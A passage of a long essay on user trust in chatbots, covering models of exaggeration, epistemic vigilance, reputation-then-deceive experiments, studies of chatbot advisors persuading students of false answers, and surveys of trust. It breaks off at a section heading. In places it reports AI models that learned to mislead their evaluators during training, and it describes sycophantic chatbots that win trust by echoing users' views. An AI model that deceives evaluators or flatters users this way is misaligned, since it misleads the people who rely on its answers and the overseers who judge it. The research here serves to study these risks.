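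Suppose a share is worth $100 and an analyst wants investors to value it at $110 on average. If half of the investors are credulous, the analyst says it is worth $120. The credulous investors believe this, while the sophisticated ones know the analyst's aim and work back to $100, so the average is $110. If only one investor in ten is credulous, the analyst has to say $200 to get the same average.

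So making most of the audience more sophisticated need not reduce the total error. In this example, the average investor overvalues the share by $10 in both cases, but now a few people are badly wrong instead of many being moderately wrong. An observer who looked only at typical users would conclude that deception had nearly disappeared.

The result depends on the analyst being able to claim any value, however high, and on credulous investors never becoming suspicious. Real investors would probably balk at a figure of $200 for a $100 share. But exaggeration also has a benefit in the model. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, found that messages carry more precise information when the receiver may be naive than when everyone is fully strategic. A sophisticated investor can learn the share's exact value by deflating the analyst's figure, while two sophisticated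 parties could only communicate vaguely, so sophisticated investors have little reason to complain about exaggeration. Kartik and colleagues see a case for rules that separate a bank's research from its investment business, since these would protect naive investors without affecting sophisticated ones.

A chatbot can learn to mislead people through training, without anyone scheming as the analyst does. The small models that Wen and colleagues studied learned to mislead their evaluators, who were in a sense credulous receivers. How much harm follows depends on users' psychology, specifically on how many of them are like the credulous investors.

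### Vigilance and the habit of belief

In 2010, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues gave the name "epistemic vigilance" to the mental abilities that people use to avoid being misinformed by others. They argued that if listening had usually harmed people, people would have stopped listening, and speakers would then have had no reason to speak. Since people still do both, listeners must filter what they hear well enough to usually benefit from listening.

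Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance toward the source from vigilance toward the content. Vigilance toward the source means asking whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, which in Bayes' rule means estimating a and b. Vigilance toward the content means comparing a claim with what one already believes, which p represents. Children of about four already show some vigilance toward the source, preferring to learn the name of a new object from someone who has named familiar objects correctly.

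Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argued more broadly that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. He argues that propaganda and advertising mostly fail to change minds, and that when they seem to succeed, the audience often already agreed. If anything, he thinks people are too stubborn and ignore good advice. A related argument from evolution is that a short conversation with an untrusted stranger should seldom sway an important decision, because rivals could easily have exploited anyone who was so easily persuaded.

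Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, applied this kind of reasoning to generative AI. They judged three fears overblown: that it would make misinformation more plentiful, better made and more closely tailored to each person. If people reject most claims that clash with what they know, ten times as many fabricated articles will produce far fewer than ten times as many false beliefs. The 2024 elections were an early test, and Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that the large effects many had predicted did not occur and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

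This is good evidence about political propaganda, which usually comes from strangers and reaches people who already have firm opinions and also hear from the other side. A person who asks a chatbot which herbicide to use has chosen the source, has no firm opinion and hears no opposing view. Mercier's argument is less reassuring in that case, because people resist propaganda by holding to opinions they already have. Simon also limited the scope of the 2023 argument, saying in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* that the aim was not to "dismiss all concerns around the technology".

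The communication researcher Timothy Levine starts from the observation that people are bad at spotting lies. In experiments, they typically judge correctly whether a statement is true or a lie about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Levine's truth-default theory, people normally assume others are being honest without thinking about it. They begin to doubt only when something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction with known facts, or a warning from someone else.

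Believing people by default is sensible when most statements are true. If 95% are true, a person who believes everything is right more often than someone who judges each statement separately with 54% accuracy. But a person who believes by default will also believe a falsehood when nothing prompts suspicion.

Vigilance and truth-default theories are similar in that both allow for people reacting sensibly to reasons for doubt. They differ on whether people always look for such reasons or react only when one appears. For chatbots, this difference matters less than whether the user sees any reason for doubt. A chatbot's hallucination comes with no nervous pause and usually no visible motive, and users can notice that it contradicts known facts only if they know those facts. A warning in small print is easily missed, as Wu's was.

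Vigilance toward the source should still work over time if the source makes mistakes that people notice. But a vigilant listener is also supposed to relax when a source has a good record, as Wu did.

### Sources that earn trust first

A source that plans to deceive has a strong reason to build a good record first. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge only by the other's actions. Providing accurate and valuable information builds credibility. An unfriendly source may therefore behave exactly like a friendly one for some time, then exploit that credibility when enough is at stake.

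Ettinger and Jehiel's *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* gives the example of Vincent, a waiter described in a book on influence by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. When the first guest in a large party ordered a starter, Vincent would confide that it was not at its best that evening and suggest a cheaper one. After showing the guests that he was on their side, he would later recommend the most expensive wine.

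They tested the tactic on students in Paris. In each round, a sender and a receiver played 20 periods together. In each period, the sender knew whether the answer was 0 or 1 and sent a message, which could be false. The receiver then chose a number between 0 and 1, earning more the closer it was to the truth, and learned the right answer afterwards. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more when the receiver did badly, and receivers knew only that these people lied half the time on average.

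Among the human senders, 28% told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period, twice the rate expected if everyone had reasoned perfectly. These senders earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who had lied earlier.

It worked because many receivers misapplied a correct statistic. In a group of 100 senders, 20 of them computers, all 20 computers would tell the truth four times in a row. If each human message had an even chance of being false, only 5 of the 80 humans (one in 16) would do the same. Computers would then make up four-fifths of the senders with a clean record, and the chance of a lie from this group in the fifth period would be 10%. In fact, about 22 of the 80 humans had kept a clean record in order to lie in that period, so the real chance was slightly over half.

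Of the receivers who had seen no lie in the first four periods, 57% became no more cautious in the fifth. Another 24% trusted the sender more and more over those four periods, then became cautious in the fifth, when more was at stake. The cautious group had higher expected earnings, 695 points against 615. Telling receivers how the senders were paid made little difference in the first two rounds, though receivers showed some learning after that.

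The same experiment also supports the view that deception limits itself. Ettinger and Jehiel measured distrust by the distance between the message and the receiver's guess, where 0 means taking the message at face value and 0.5 means ignoring it. The distance averaged about 0.3 in the first five periods for receivers who had not yet seen a lie. Once they had seen one, it jumped to 0.475 and stayed near there for the rest of the round, so a single lie destroyed nearly all of a sender's credibility. But receivers in this game learned the truth after every message, which chatbot users rarely do, and the sender could choose when to be found out.

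Sobel's theory also gives a reason for optimism, because the value of a reputation can keep people honest in long relationships without a binding contract. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions has years of income to lose, and few single lies could be worth that much to it. The danger is greater where one decision matters far more than the rest, or where the deployer does not expect the customer to return.

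An assistant can earn trust and later mislead people without anyone planning it. Users soon find out if it is wrong about recipes, train times or spelling. If it proves dependable on these, they may also trust it on medicine or politics, where they would not soon notice errors. This trust is also the main answer to the evolutionary argument about strangers, because wariness toward untrusted parties offers little protection against a companion or assistant that someone has talked to every day for a year. Friends and partners probably influence people's opinions more than any advertisement does, although good measurements are scarce. A chatbot can offer far more hours of personal conversation than a propagandist could pay humans to supply.

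Wu's year with the chatbot followed the same pattern as Vincent's scheme, although the serious mistake presumably came when it did by chance. If a user's trust grows with every good answer, it will be at its highest when the first bad one arrives.

### What blanket distrust costs

If users learn to distrust chatbots but cannot tell true answers from false ones, they face the dilemma that Evans and colleagues describe, and lose truths along with the falsehoods. The number of truths they lose for each falsehood they avoid depends only on the error rate.

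| Share of answers that are false | True answers lost for each false one avoided |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, ignoring it makes sense only when believing a false answer does more than 19 times as much harm as believing a true one does good. A bad film recommendation clearly doesn't do that much harm, but a herbicide that may kill ten hectares of sesame easily could. People can often see that a decision is risky even when they can't see that an answer is wrong, so Wu could have kept trusting the chatbot about fertiliser while refusing to let it choose his herbicides.

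A user who can partly tell false answers from true ones loses far fewer truths for each falsehood she avoids. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are false, and she rejects 40 of those along with 95 of the 950 true ones. She loses about 2.4 truths for each falsehood avoided, compared with 19 if she rejected every answer. She needs to be noticeably more suspicious of the false answers than of the true ones, but she doesn't need to be an expert.

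Distrust can also spread to sources that don't deserve it. If readers can't tell which texts an AI wrote, they may discount human writers as well. Evans and colleagues list benefits that depend on justified trust in AI, such as having it act as a neutral go-between in a deal or contribute findings that scientists can build on. A general refusal to believe chatbots would rule these out even for a system that was always truthful. This would be the babbling outcome of the cheap-talk model, in which listeners ignore the source even though it has useful information.

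The table also shows why this defence weakens as models improve. When one answer in five was false, a user who ignored the chatbot gave up four true answers to avoid each false one, and many people would reasonably have accepted that. When one in a hundred is false, the user gives up 99 true answers to avoid each false one, and ignoring the chatbot looks foolish for almost any everyday question. Sensible users will then believe nearly everything it tells them, including the one answer in a hundred that is false.

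## Whether users learn from an AI system's mistakes

A user who believes nearly everything a chatbot says can still come to rely on it less after it gives a wrong answer, but only if the user discovers the mistake and connects it to the chatbot. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments.

### Four conversations and a fifth

Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in each answer. Half of the questions were about physics and the rest were about probability, logic and general knowledge. The questions were hard, and participants got about half of them right, no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", a chatbot that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged little more than one. Afterwards the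 participant answered the question again.

The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. In one group it argued for the right answer all four times, in another twice, and in a third never. In every group it agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the study mainly measured how often participants switched to its answer.

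In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the right answer on screen after each conversation with an AI advisor. They had been so unsure about the fifth question that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. On that question, the advisor that had always been right persuaded 95% of its students, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%.

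The students did learn something. Over the first four conversations, the always-wrong advisor's persuasiveness when it disagreed with them fell from 56% to 35%, while the always-right advisor's rose from 80% to 95%. But most students still followed the always-wrong advisor the fifth time, even though four errors in four attempts is about as clear a warning as any user could get.

A simple formula shows how far four answers should move someone. If every level of reliability seems equally likely at the start, the best estimate afterwards is:

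estimated reliability = (right answers + 1) ÷ (all answers + 2)

An advisor with four right answers out of four has an estimated 5/6 (83%) chance of being right on the fifth question. The estimate is 50% for an advisor with two right answers and 1/6 (17%) for one with none. The average student was in effect about 60% sure of their original answer to the fifth question. Going by the record alone, that student should have switched to the always-right advisor's answer and ignored the other two advisors.

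The students had some excuse, because the advisor gave arguments they could judge on their merits, and on the fifth question it was right about half the time. Their earlier experience of chatbots is a weak excuse. Someone who has seen 90 right answers out of 100 and then sees four wrong ones would still estimate reliability at about 86%, but a chatbot that is right 90% of the time gives four wrong answers in a row only once in 10,000 tries. Students who noticed the run of errors had good reason to think that this advisor was different from the chatbots they had used before.

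### When nobody reveals the answer

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but never showed them the right answers. In the fifth conversation, the three advisors persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of the students, respectively, even though the third advisor had been wrong in all four earlier conversations.

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to see the right answers or not, which ruled out the explanation that the first two experiments had recruited different kinds of people. It also made persuasion harder by using as the fifth question the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the advisor always argued for a false answer. Only about 3% of students would have switched answers by chance.

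The table shows how many participants adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation. It includes Experiment 4, which compared AI advisors with human ones.

| Experiment | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure students, answers shown | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure students, answers not shown | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: confident students, answers shown | 67% | not tested | 21% |
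| 3: confident students, answers not shown | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI advisor, answers shown | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human advisor, answers shown | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Without ground-truth feedback, the always-wrong advisor in Experiment 3 did slightly better than the always-right one, though the difference could easily be chance. With feedback, it did much worse.

Feedback protected students from an advisor with a bad record, but it also seems to have made them easier to mislead when the advisor had a good record. Of the students who had seen that the advisor was right four times, 67% then gave up a correct answer on its advice, even though they had been almost certain of it. The figure was 38% among students whose advisor had been right just as often but who never saw the answers. Part of this difference may be because feedback also showed students that two of their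 own most confident answers had been wrong.

Some students in Experiment 3 got no conversation, only a one-line hint naming an answer as correct. These hints persuaded fewer people than conversation did, whatever the advisor's record, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% of students followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Students may therefore have learned how far to trust the advisor without forming any relationship with it.

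Students who never saw the answers could still detect some falsehoods. In the first conversation of Experiment 2, an advisor that disagreed with them persuaded 88% of them when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood. Across the four experiments, this advantage for the truth was about 17 percentage points among people who started out 90% confident and about one point among those who started out 50% confident.

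Bare hints gave the truth no such advantage, so people were probably noticing bad arguments. Some falsehoods are hard to argue for. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and chatbots instructed to argue for day 5 gave up in 54% of conversations.

But students who resisted a false claim did not then doubt the advisor who had made it. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Students did report some suspicion in a questionnaire after Experiment 2. They rated how often their advisor had been wrong at 4.0 out of 7 if it had always been wrong and 3.0 if it had always been right. Their behaviour in the fifth conversation did not reflect this difference.

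Students who did see the answers knew that the always-wrong advisor was unreliable, but not why. They rated honest mistakes 5.7 out of 7 as an explanation and deliberate instructions to mislead 5.9. The right response depends on the cause. If an advisor makes honest mistakes, its record on similar questions is a fair guide to its next answer. But an advisor that someone has told to mislead will give wrong answers wherever that person stands to gain, even if its record on other questions is good.

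These percentages would probably be lower in ordinary use. The advisors had instructions to persuade and always disagreed in the last conversation. Participants had agreed not to look anything up and earned nothing extra for being right. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and each participant had only five short chats, in a single sitting. But every group worked under the same conditions, so these limitations cast less doubt on the difference that feedback made than on the overall level of persuasion.

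Ordinary users have a harder task in one respect, because they often don't find out whether an answer was right. Jones and colleagues point out that financial or dietary advice may take months to show results, that a failed job application has many possible causes, and that most historical or personal questions are never settled. Real chatbots also make far fewer mistakes than the always-wrong advisor, so users have fewer to learn from. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and the user finds out the truth about one answer in ten, the user will discover, on average, one mistake in every 200 answers.

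### Trust that starts high

In Experiment 4, American adults recruited online discussed the questions either with GPT-5 or with another participant, who had the same instructions to persuade. All saw the right answers afterwards. Across the five conversations, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65%.

The gap appeared in the first conversation, where 83% of participants went along with the AI and 50% with the human when the advisor disagreed with them. After four right answers, the AI's figure rose only to 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained".

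The evidence that people lose trust is stronger than the evidence that they don't gain it. The figure started at 83%, which left little room for it to rise, and it started that high partly because the first conversations contained a larger share of true claims than the last. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations in which the advisor was equally likely to be right, a perfect record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%, but raised human advisors' success only from 50% to 51%.

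Part of the AI's advantage was deserved. Even when arguing for the right answer, human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One human advisor said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A listener who knows some physics might well trust that advisor less, even after learning that the answer was right.

Some older research suggests that people would trust machines less. Experiments published in 2015 introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithm would serve them better. But experiments in 2019 found that people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's, a pattern called "algorithm appreciation".

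In Experiment 4, people held mistakes against the AI more than against the human, as algorithm aversion predicts. When the advisor was right only half the time, the AI's success rate fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, while the human's fell from 50% to 45%. But the AI had started so far ahead that, after two mistakes in four conversations, it still did about as well as a human who had made none. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect software to behave consistently and so treat its past errors as stronger evidence of future ones.

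### Judging an advisor by one's own opinions

Earlier experiments with human or simulated human advisors had found that people could learn who was reliable without ever seeing the correct answers. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) asked 46 people which of two boxes contained more dots. Four virtual advisors, each with a face and a voice, offered opinions. Two were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback.

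Participants rated the more accurate advisors as more competent, and the tone made no clear difference to this. The group without the tone showed the same tendency, but it had only 23 people, and its evidence is weak on its own (p = 0.07).

Pescetelli and Yeung's explanation is that people use their own opinions to test the advisor. Let a be the chance that the listener is right and b the chance that the advisor is right. If the two make their mistakes independently, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

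agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A listener who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better advisors on 62% of questions and with the worse ones on 54%. The difference is small, but participants heard from each advisor about 100 times. They could tell the advisors apart more reliably by giving more weight to disagreements on questions where they felt sure.

This test could not work in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. They chose the first four questions so that each participant had answered two correctly and two incorrectly, which makes a equal to 0.5. The formula then gives 50% agreement however accurate the advisor is. Participants could not rely on their confidence either, because they had felt sure about the two wrong answers. Outside the laboratory, people are presumably right more often when they feel sure, so they may learn more about a chatbot without feedback than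 these students did.

But a chatbot can agree with its user often without being accurate. Suppose a user is right about 70% of the questions she asks. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently will agree with her on 66% of them. A sycophantic chatbot that repeats her own view will always agree with her and be right 70% of the time. If she judges accuracy by agreement, the sycophantic chatbot will seem perfect to her. A chatbot that shares popular misconceptions with its user also benefits, but less. When Pescetelli and Yeung made the advisors' opinions depend on the participant's own, participants' trust became distorted in the ways this reasoning predicts.

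Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that advisors get a reputation quickly and lose a good one more easily than they gain it. Their participants estimated the dates of historical events and received an advisor's estimate with a range around it. As Jones and colleagues point out, an advisor who dates the American constitution to 1450 reveals how little he knows, as does one whose range runs from 1100 to 2020. A wrong answer reveals less when there are only two possible answers. A chatbot can also explain away an odd answer, while the advisors in this study gave only dates.

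Everyday questions to chatbots fall somewhere between these cases. A long answer contains many details, any of which the user might recognize as absurd. But people mostly ask about things they don't know, so an absurd detail may look as plausible to them as the rest.

### Which mistakes people hold against a system

Users who find out about errors treat some differently from others. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, had 364 people play either a military operator looking for security threats or a social media moderator protecting children. They watched an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system made one mistake, flagging a harmless image as dangerous. The mistake was either serious or minor and came first, last or at a random point.

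Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a serious mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Some participants who saw the mistake first said their opinion recovered as they saw more correct classifications.

In every group that saw a mistake, the system was right about 13 of 14 images, so the differences in trust among these groups did not reflect differences in accuracy. It is reasonable to give more weight to a serious mistake, because it does more harm, but harder to justify giving more weight to a mistake because it came last. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by arranging a session to end with its system's best results.

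The evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence on severity. The clear differences between individual groups were all in the military role, and the combined effect of severity and timing weakened (p = 0.08) when Freel and colleagues excluded people who had seen no mistake. They also asked about trust just after the last image, when a late mistake was still recent, and did not measure whether participants would act on the system's labels.

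People also seem to judge a mistake by how easy the task looks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier experiments in which people thought a system less accurate if it failed at an easy task than if it failed at a hard one. Judging this way makes sense for human advisors, since an accountant who can't add is unlikely to be good at tax law, but it works poorly for language models, which may miscount the letters in a word and still answer a hard medical question correctly. A user who gives up on a chatbot because it failed a spelling question may be misjudging how well it would answer harder ones.

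People who see the right answer after each question can become too distrustful of an AI system. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. The system answered 60 questions and stated its confidence in each answer. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then saw the right answer. Normally the system was right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. For one group, it gave five confident wrong answers in a row after the tenth question and then went back to normal.

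Those five answers affected people for the rest of the game. People who had seen them bet about 5 cents per question on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that had not, and afterwards earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. In the last 20 questions, they judged the answers nearly as well as the other group (90% right compared with 92%) but still bet less. A single confident error had no clear effect.

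Participants were betting on their own judgement of the system, so the bets only partly measure trust in it. Someone sure that an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents, so a low bet probably means that the participant no longer knew what to make of the system's stated confidence. The game took less than seven minutes on average, so it is weak evidence about whether distrust lasts for weeks.

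People vary a great deal in how they respond to an AI system's mistakes. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes a small pilot study of chatbot advice on cybersecurity, in which one participant said their trust was "shattered" and did not trust the chatbot at all after that. In other cases, participants followed advice they distrusted.

### Warnings and training

If users seldom learn the right answers, a developer could at least warn them that some answers will be wrong. Jones and colleagues warned every participant that the advisor might not always be correct and told them to think critically. In Experiment 2, the always-wrong advisor still persuaded 89% of students. No group went without the warning, so it may have helped a little, but it clearly did not make people wary enough.

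*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested a stronger warning on 131 participants. They sorted images, either deciding whether a picture was a photograph or AI-made or learning to tell two types of geometric shape apart. They worked alone in the first session and with advice that supposedly came from an AI in the second. Before the second session, they all read that the AI was good at the task and that they should use its advice. Half also read instructions to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

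The warning made almost no difference. People who had read it accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% for the others, and 85% of the right advice, compared with 86%. The warning seemed to help in one of the four versions of the experiment and to do slight harm in two others.

The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, and then 90% again. Participants' stated trust did not clearly fall until accuracy dropped below 75%, and it did not recover when the advice improved. Their performance still returned to its earlier level, so they seem to have kept using advice they said they trusted less.

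Where a warning appears may matter. Peters and Scharlau cite one study in which showing people a disclaimer before they talked to a chatbot did not change their attitudes to its answers, and another in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced overreliance. But even a disclaimer that stays on screen doesn't help users who don't read it, as with Wu, who never noticed the small print.

A general warning also doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped people's decisions by how much they trusted an AI assistant at the time. People accepted wrong advice most often when their trust was highest, and rejected right advice most often when it was low. If a warning only makes everyone somewhat less trusting, they will accept less wrong advice but reject more right advice.

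Training could be more effective if it taught people where chatbots tend to fail. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, gives some indirect support for this. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to reach the right answer, and people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to. But nobody had trained these participants, and those who knew more about chatbots may also have been more careful or better at searching.

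Teaching people more about the subject may not be enough. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who rated themselves as experts in physics or logic did better on the initial questions but were no harder to persuade of wrong answers. Participants who enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. The advisor's success fell by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in that trait. By comparison, the always-wrong advisor's success in Experiment 3 was 27 points lower among students who saw the right answers than among those who did not.

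### Trust carried over to answers nobody checks

Users soon notice when an assistant gets recipes or train times wrong. If it is reliable on these, they can also come to trust its judgment on subjects where nobody has tested it. In time, a user may prefer its advice to that of friends and let it choose and summarise the news.

Suppose a user has been able to check 40 of a chatbot's answers, and all 40 were right. By the same formula as before, she should estimate its reliability at 41/42, or about 98%. If she applies that figure to everything, she will expect about two wrong answers in every hundred that she can't check. If the chatbot gets only 70% of those right, she will get 30 wrong answers.

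More experience of the same kind makes the problem worse. After 400 right answers out of 400, the user's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy rises to 99.8%, but it is still right about only 70% of the things she can't check.

Her estimate is reasonable for answers like the ones she has checked, but she wrongly assumes that the others are just as reliable. If she kept separate records for the two kinds, the formula would put the unchecked kind at 50%, because she would have no evidence about it. That is too low, since a chatbot that is good at recipes is probably not hopeless at history. The best estimate is between 50% and hers, and depends on how similar the tasks are.

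Keeping a single record also weakens the effect of bad news. Suppose she later learns the truth about ten of the answers she had been unable to check, and three were wrong. In a separate record, seven right answers out of ten give an estimate of 8/12, or 67%, which is close to the truth. If she instead adds these ten answers to her 40 earlier successes, she gets 48/52, or 92%, which is much too high for the questions that worry her.

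When an AI system makes mistakes on one subject, users probably trust it less on other subjects too, but by a smaller amount. In another version of their betting game, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia questions with mathematics and had the system give confident wrong answers on only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other, a little over half as much. Gains in trust may well carry over in the same way, but this experiment did not test that.

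Experiment 1 by Jones and colleagues comes closer to showing that trust carries over. Of the students whose advisor had been right four times, 24 then heard it argue for a falsehood, and it persuaded 96% of them. The students had felt sure about the first four questions but had little means of judging the fifth. All five questions were of the same general kind, though, so the experiment did not test whether trust carries over between topics as different as recipes and politics.

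A user can also learn the truth too late for it to help, as Wu did when he saw his field.

The 98% and 70% figures are invented, but there is reason to expect a gap in that direction. Training on people's ratings is worst at correcting errors on questions where raters can't tell whether an answer is right, and users often can't check those answers either.

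## How much users say they trust AI, and whether they act on it

Users often can't check the answers that most need checking, so a general wariness of AI could be their main protection. Such wariness is common. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, according to The New Times, yet 66% used AI regularly. So at least 20% of respondents, or three in ten regular users, used AI regularly without being willing to trust it, and the true share is probably higher.

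Surveys from 2026 asked about chatbots in particular. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a later Pew survey about health. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys people around the world about news every year, and its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) gives the latest results for chatbots.

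| Who answered, and when | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 48,000 people in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Willingness to trust AI systems | 46% willing |
| 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | 8% a great deal or quite a bit, 59% not too much or none |
| The 2,502 of those adults who did not use chatbots | Whether "I don't trust them to give accurate information" was a reason | 45% a major reason, 30% a minor one |
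| 1,306 US adults who used chatbots for health, June 2026 | How helpful the health information was | 47% extremely or very, 48% somewhat |
| Almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, 2026 | Trust in news from AI chatbots | 20% trusted it |

These survey questions measure different things. Pew asked people who avoid chatbots whether they distrusted the answers, but did not ask users the same question. It asked users whether chatbots affected how informed they were, and 58% said chatbots helped while 10% said they hurt. Someone can feel better informed, or find an answer helpful, when the answer is wrong, as Wu presumably did before his sesame died.

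Small changes in wording can also change survey results a lot. In February, 20% of US adults told Pew they used chatbots "to get medical advice". In June, 34% said they used them for at least one of eight health-related reasons, such as understanding lab results or deciding whether to see a doctor. Use of chatbots for health may have grown in those four months, but the longer list of reasons probably explains most of the difference.

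### Who trusts chatbots more

In the Reuters Institute survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The overall figure of 20% implies that about one respondent in nine was a user, so it mostly reflects the views of people with little or no experience of getting news this way. By comparison, 37% of all respondents trusted most news most of the time.

Countries where more people trust chatbots for news also have more people who use them for it, and the link is considerably stronger than it is for social media. In the UK, only 6% trust chatbots' answers and 4% use them for news each week, according to Press Gazette. Gillespie and colleagues found more trust in emerging economies than in advanced ones. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that only 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share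 of any country.

The link between trust and use has several possible explanations. The Reuters Institute thinks trust affects whether people take up chatbots at all, because people deliberately choose to ask a chatbot for news but often come across news on social media by accident. Use might also build trust, as it did for Wu. Or people who lose trust might stop using chatbots, leaving a more trusting group of users even if nobody's trust had risen. A survey that asks each person only once cannot separate these explanations.

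It is less clear that the heaviest users trust chatbots most. Zhan and colleagues asked 220 ChatGPT users how worthwhile they found talking to it. People who used it six to ten times a week tended to find this slightly worthwhile, while those who used it more often tended to find it slightly not worthwhile. The first group had only about 11 people and the second seven, so the reversal may well be due to chance.

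Young Americans use chatbots more than older Americans do, but they are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, and 48% expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Among people aged 65 and over, 23% use chatbots and 35% expect a negative effect. People can worry about what AI will do to jobs or privacy and still believe its answer to a health question.

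Across the population as a whole, people who feel more positive about AI are more likely to use it. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. Age can't easily explain this gap, because young people are both more negative about AI and more likely to use it.

Trust also depends on the subject. Nearly everyone who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful. But when Pew asked all adults about people who turn to chatbots because they are lonely, 39% said chatbots hurt these people more than they help, and 19% said the opposite. Of the 12 respondents Zhan and colleagues interviewed, six trusted ChatGPT more on some subjects than others. For example, they were more willing to trust it with language tasks than with politics.

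People may trust a system in one respect but not in another. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of 2,002 US adults on health questions, in which people rated language models as less useful but less biased than search engines.

### Trust in what?

Chatbot use has grown quickly in the United States without a matching rise in trust in how companies handle AI. In August 2024, 33% of adults said they had ever used a chatbot. In February 2026, 49% said they currently used one, in answer to a slightly stricter question. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly stayed at 59%.

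The question was about companies, so the result doesn't establish that distrust has no effect on use. A person can think that OpenAI behaves irresponsibly and still expect ChatGPT to be right about the boiling point of ethanol, or admire the company while knowing that its chatbot invents references.

People also think of different things when they hear "AI". When Gottfried and colleagues asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind, the most common answer was chatbots, but only 29% gave it. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, 7% mentioned images and videos, and 4% gave a negative opinion instead of a technology. Answers to a question about trusting "AI systems" are therefore opinions about many things besides chatbots. About half of the people Gillespie and colleagues surveyed did not feel they understood AI or when and how it is used, according to Melbourne Business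 School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*.

Trust in a particular answer matters most for deception, and people's general opinions of AI may be a poor guide to it. Wu half doubted his chatbot when he began using it. He would probably have counted as a distrustful user in a survey at that time, but he was already asking the chatbot for farming advice.

### Whether distrustful people are more careful

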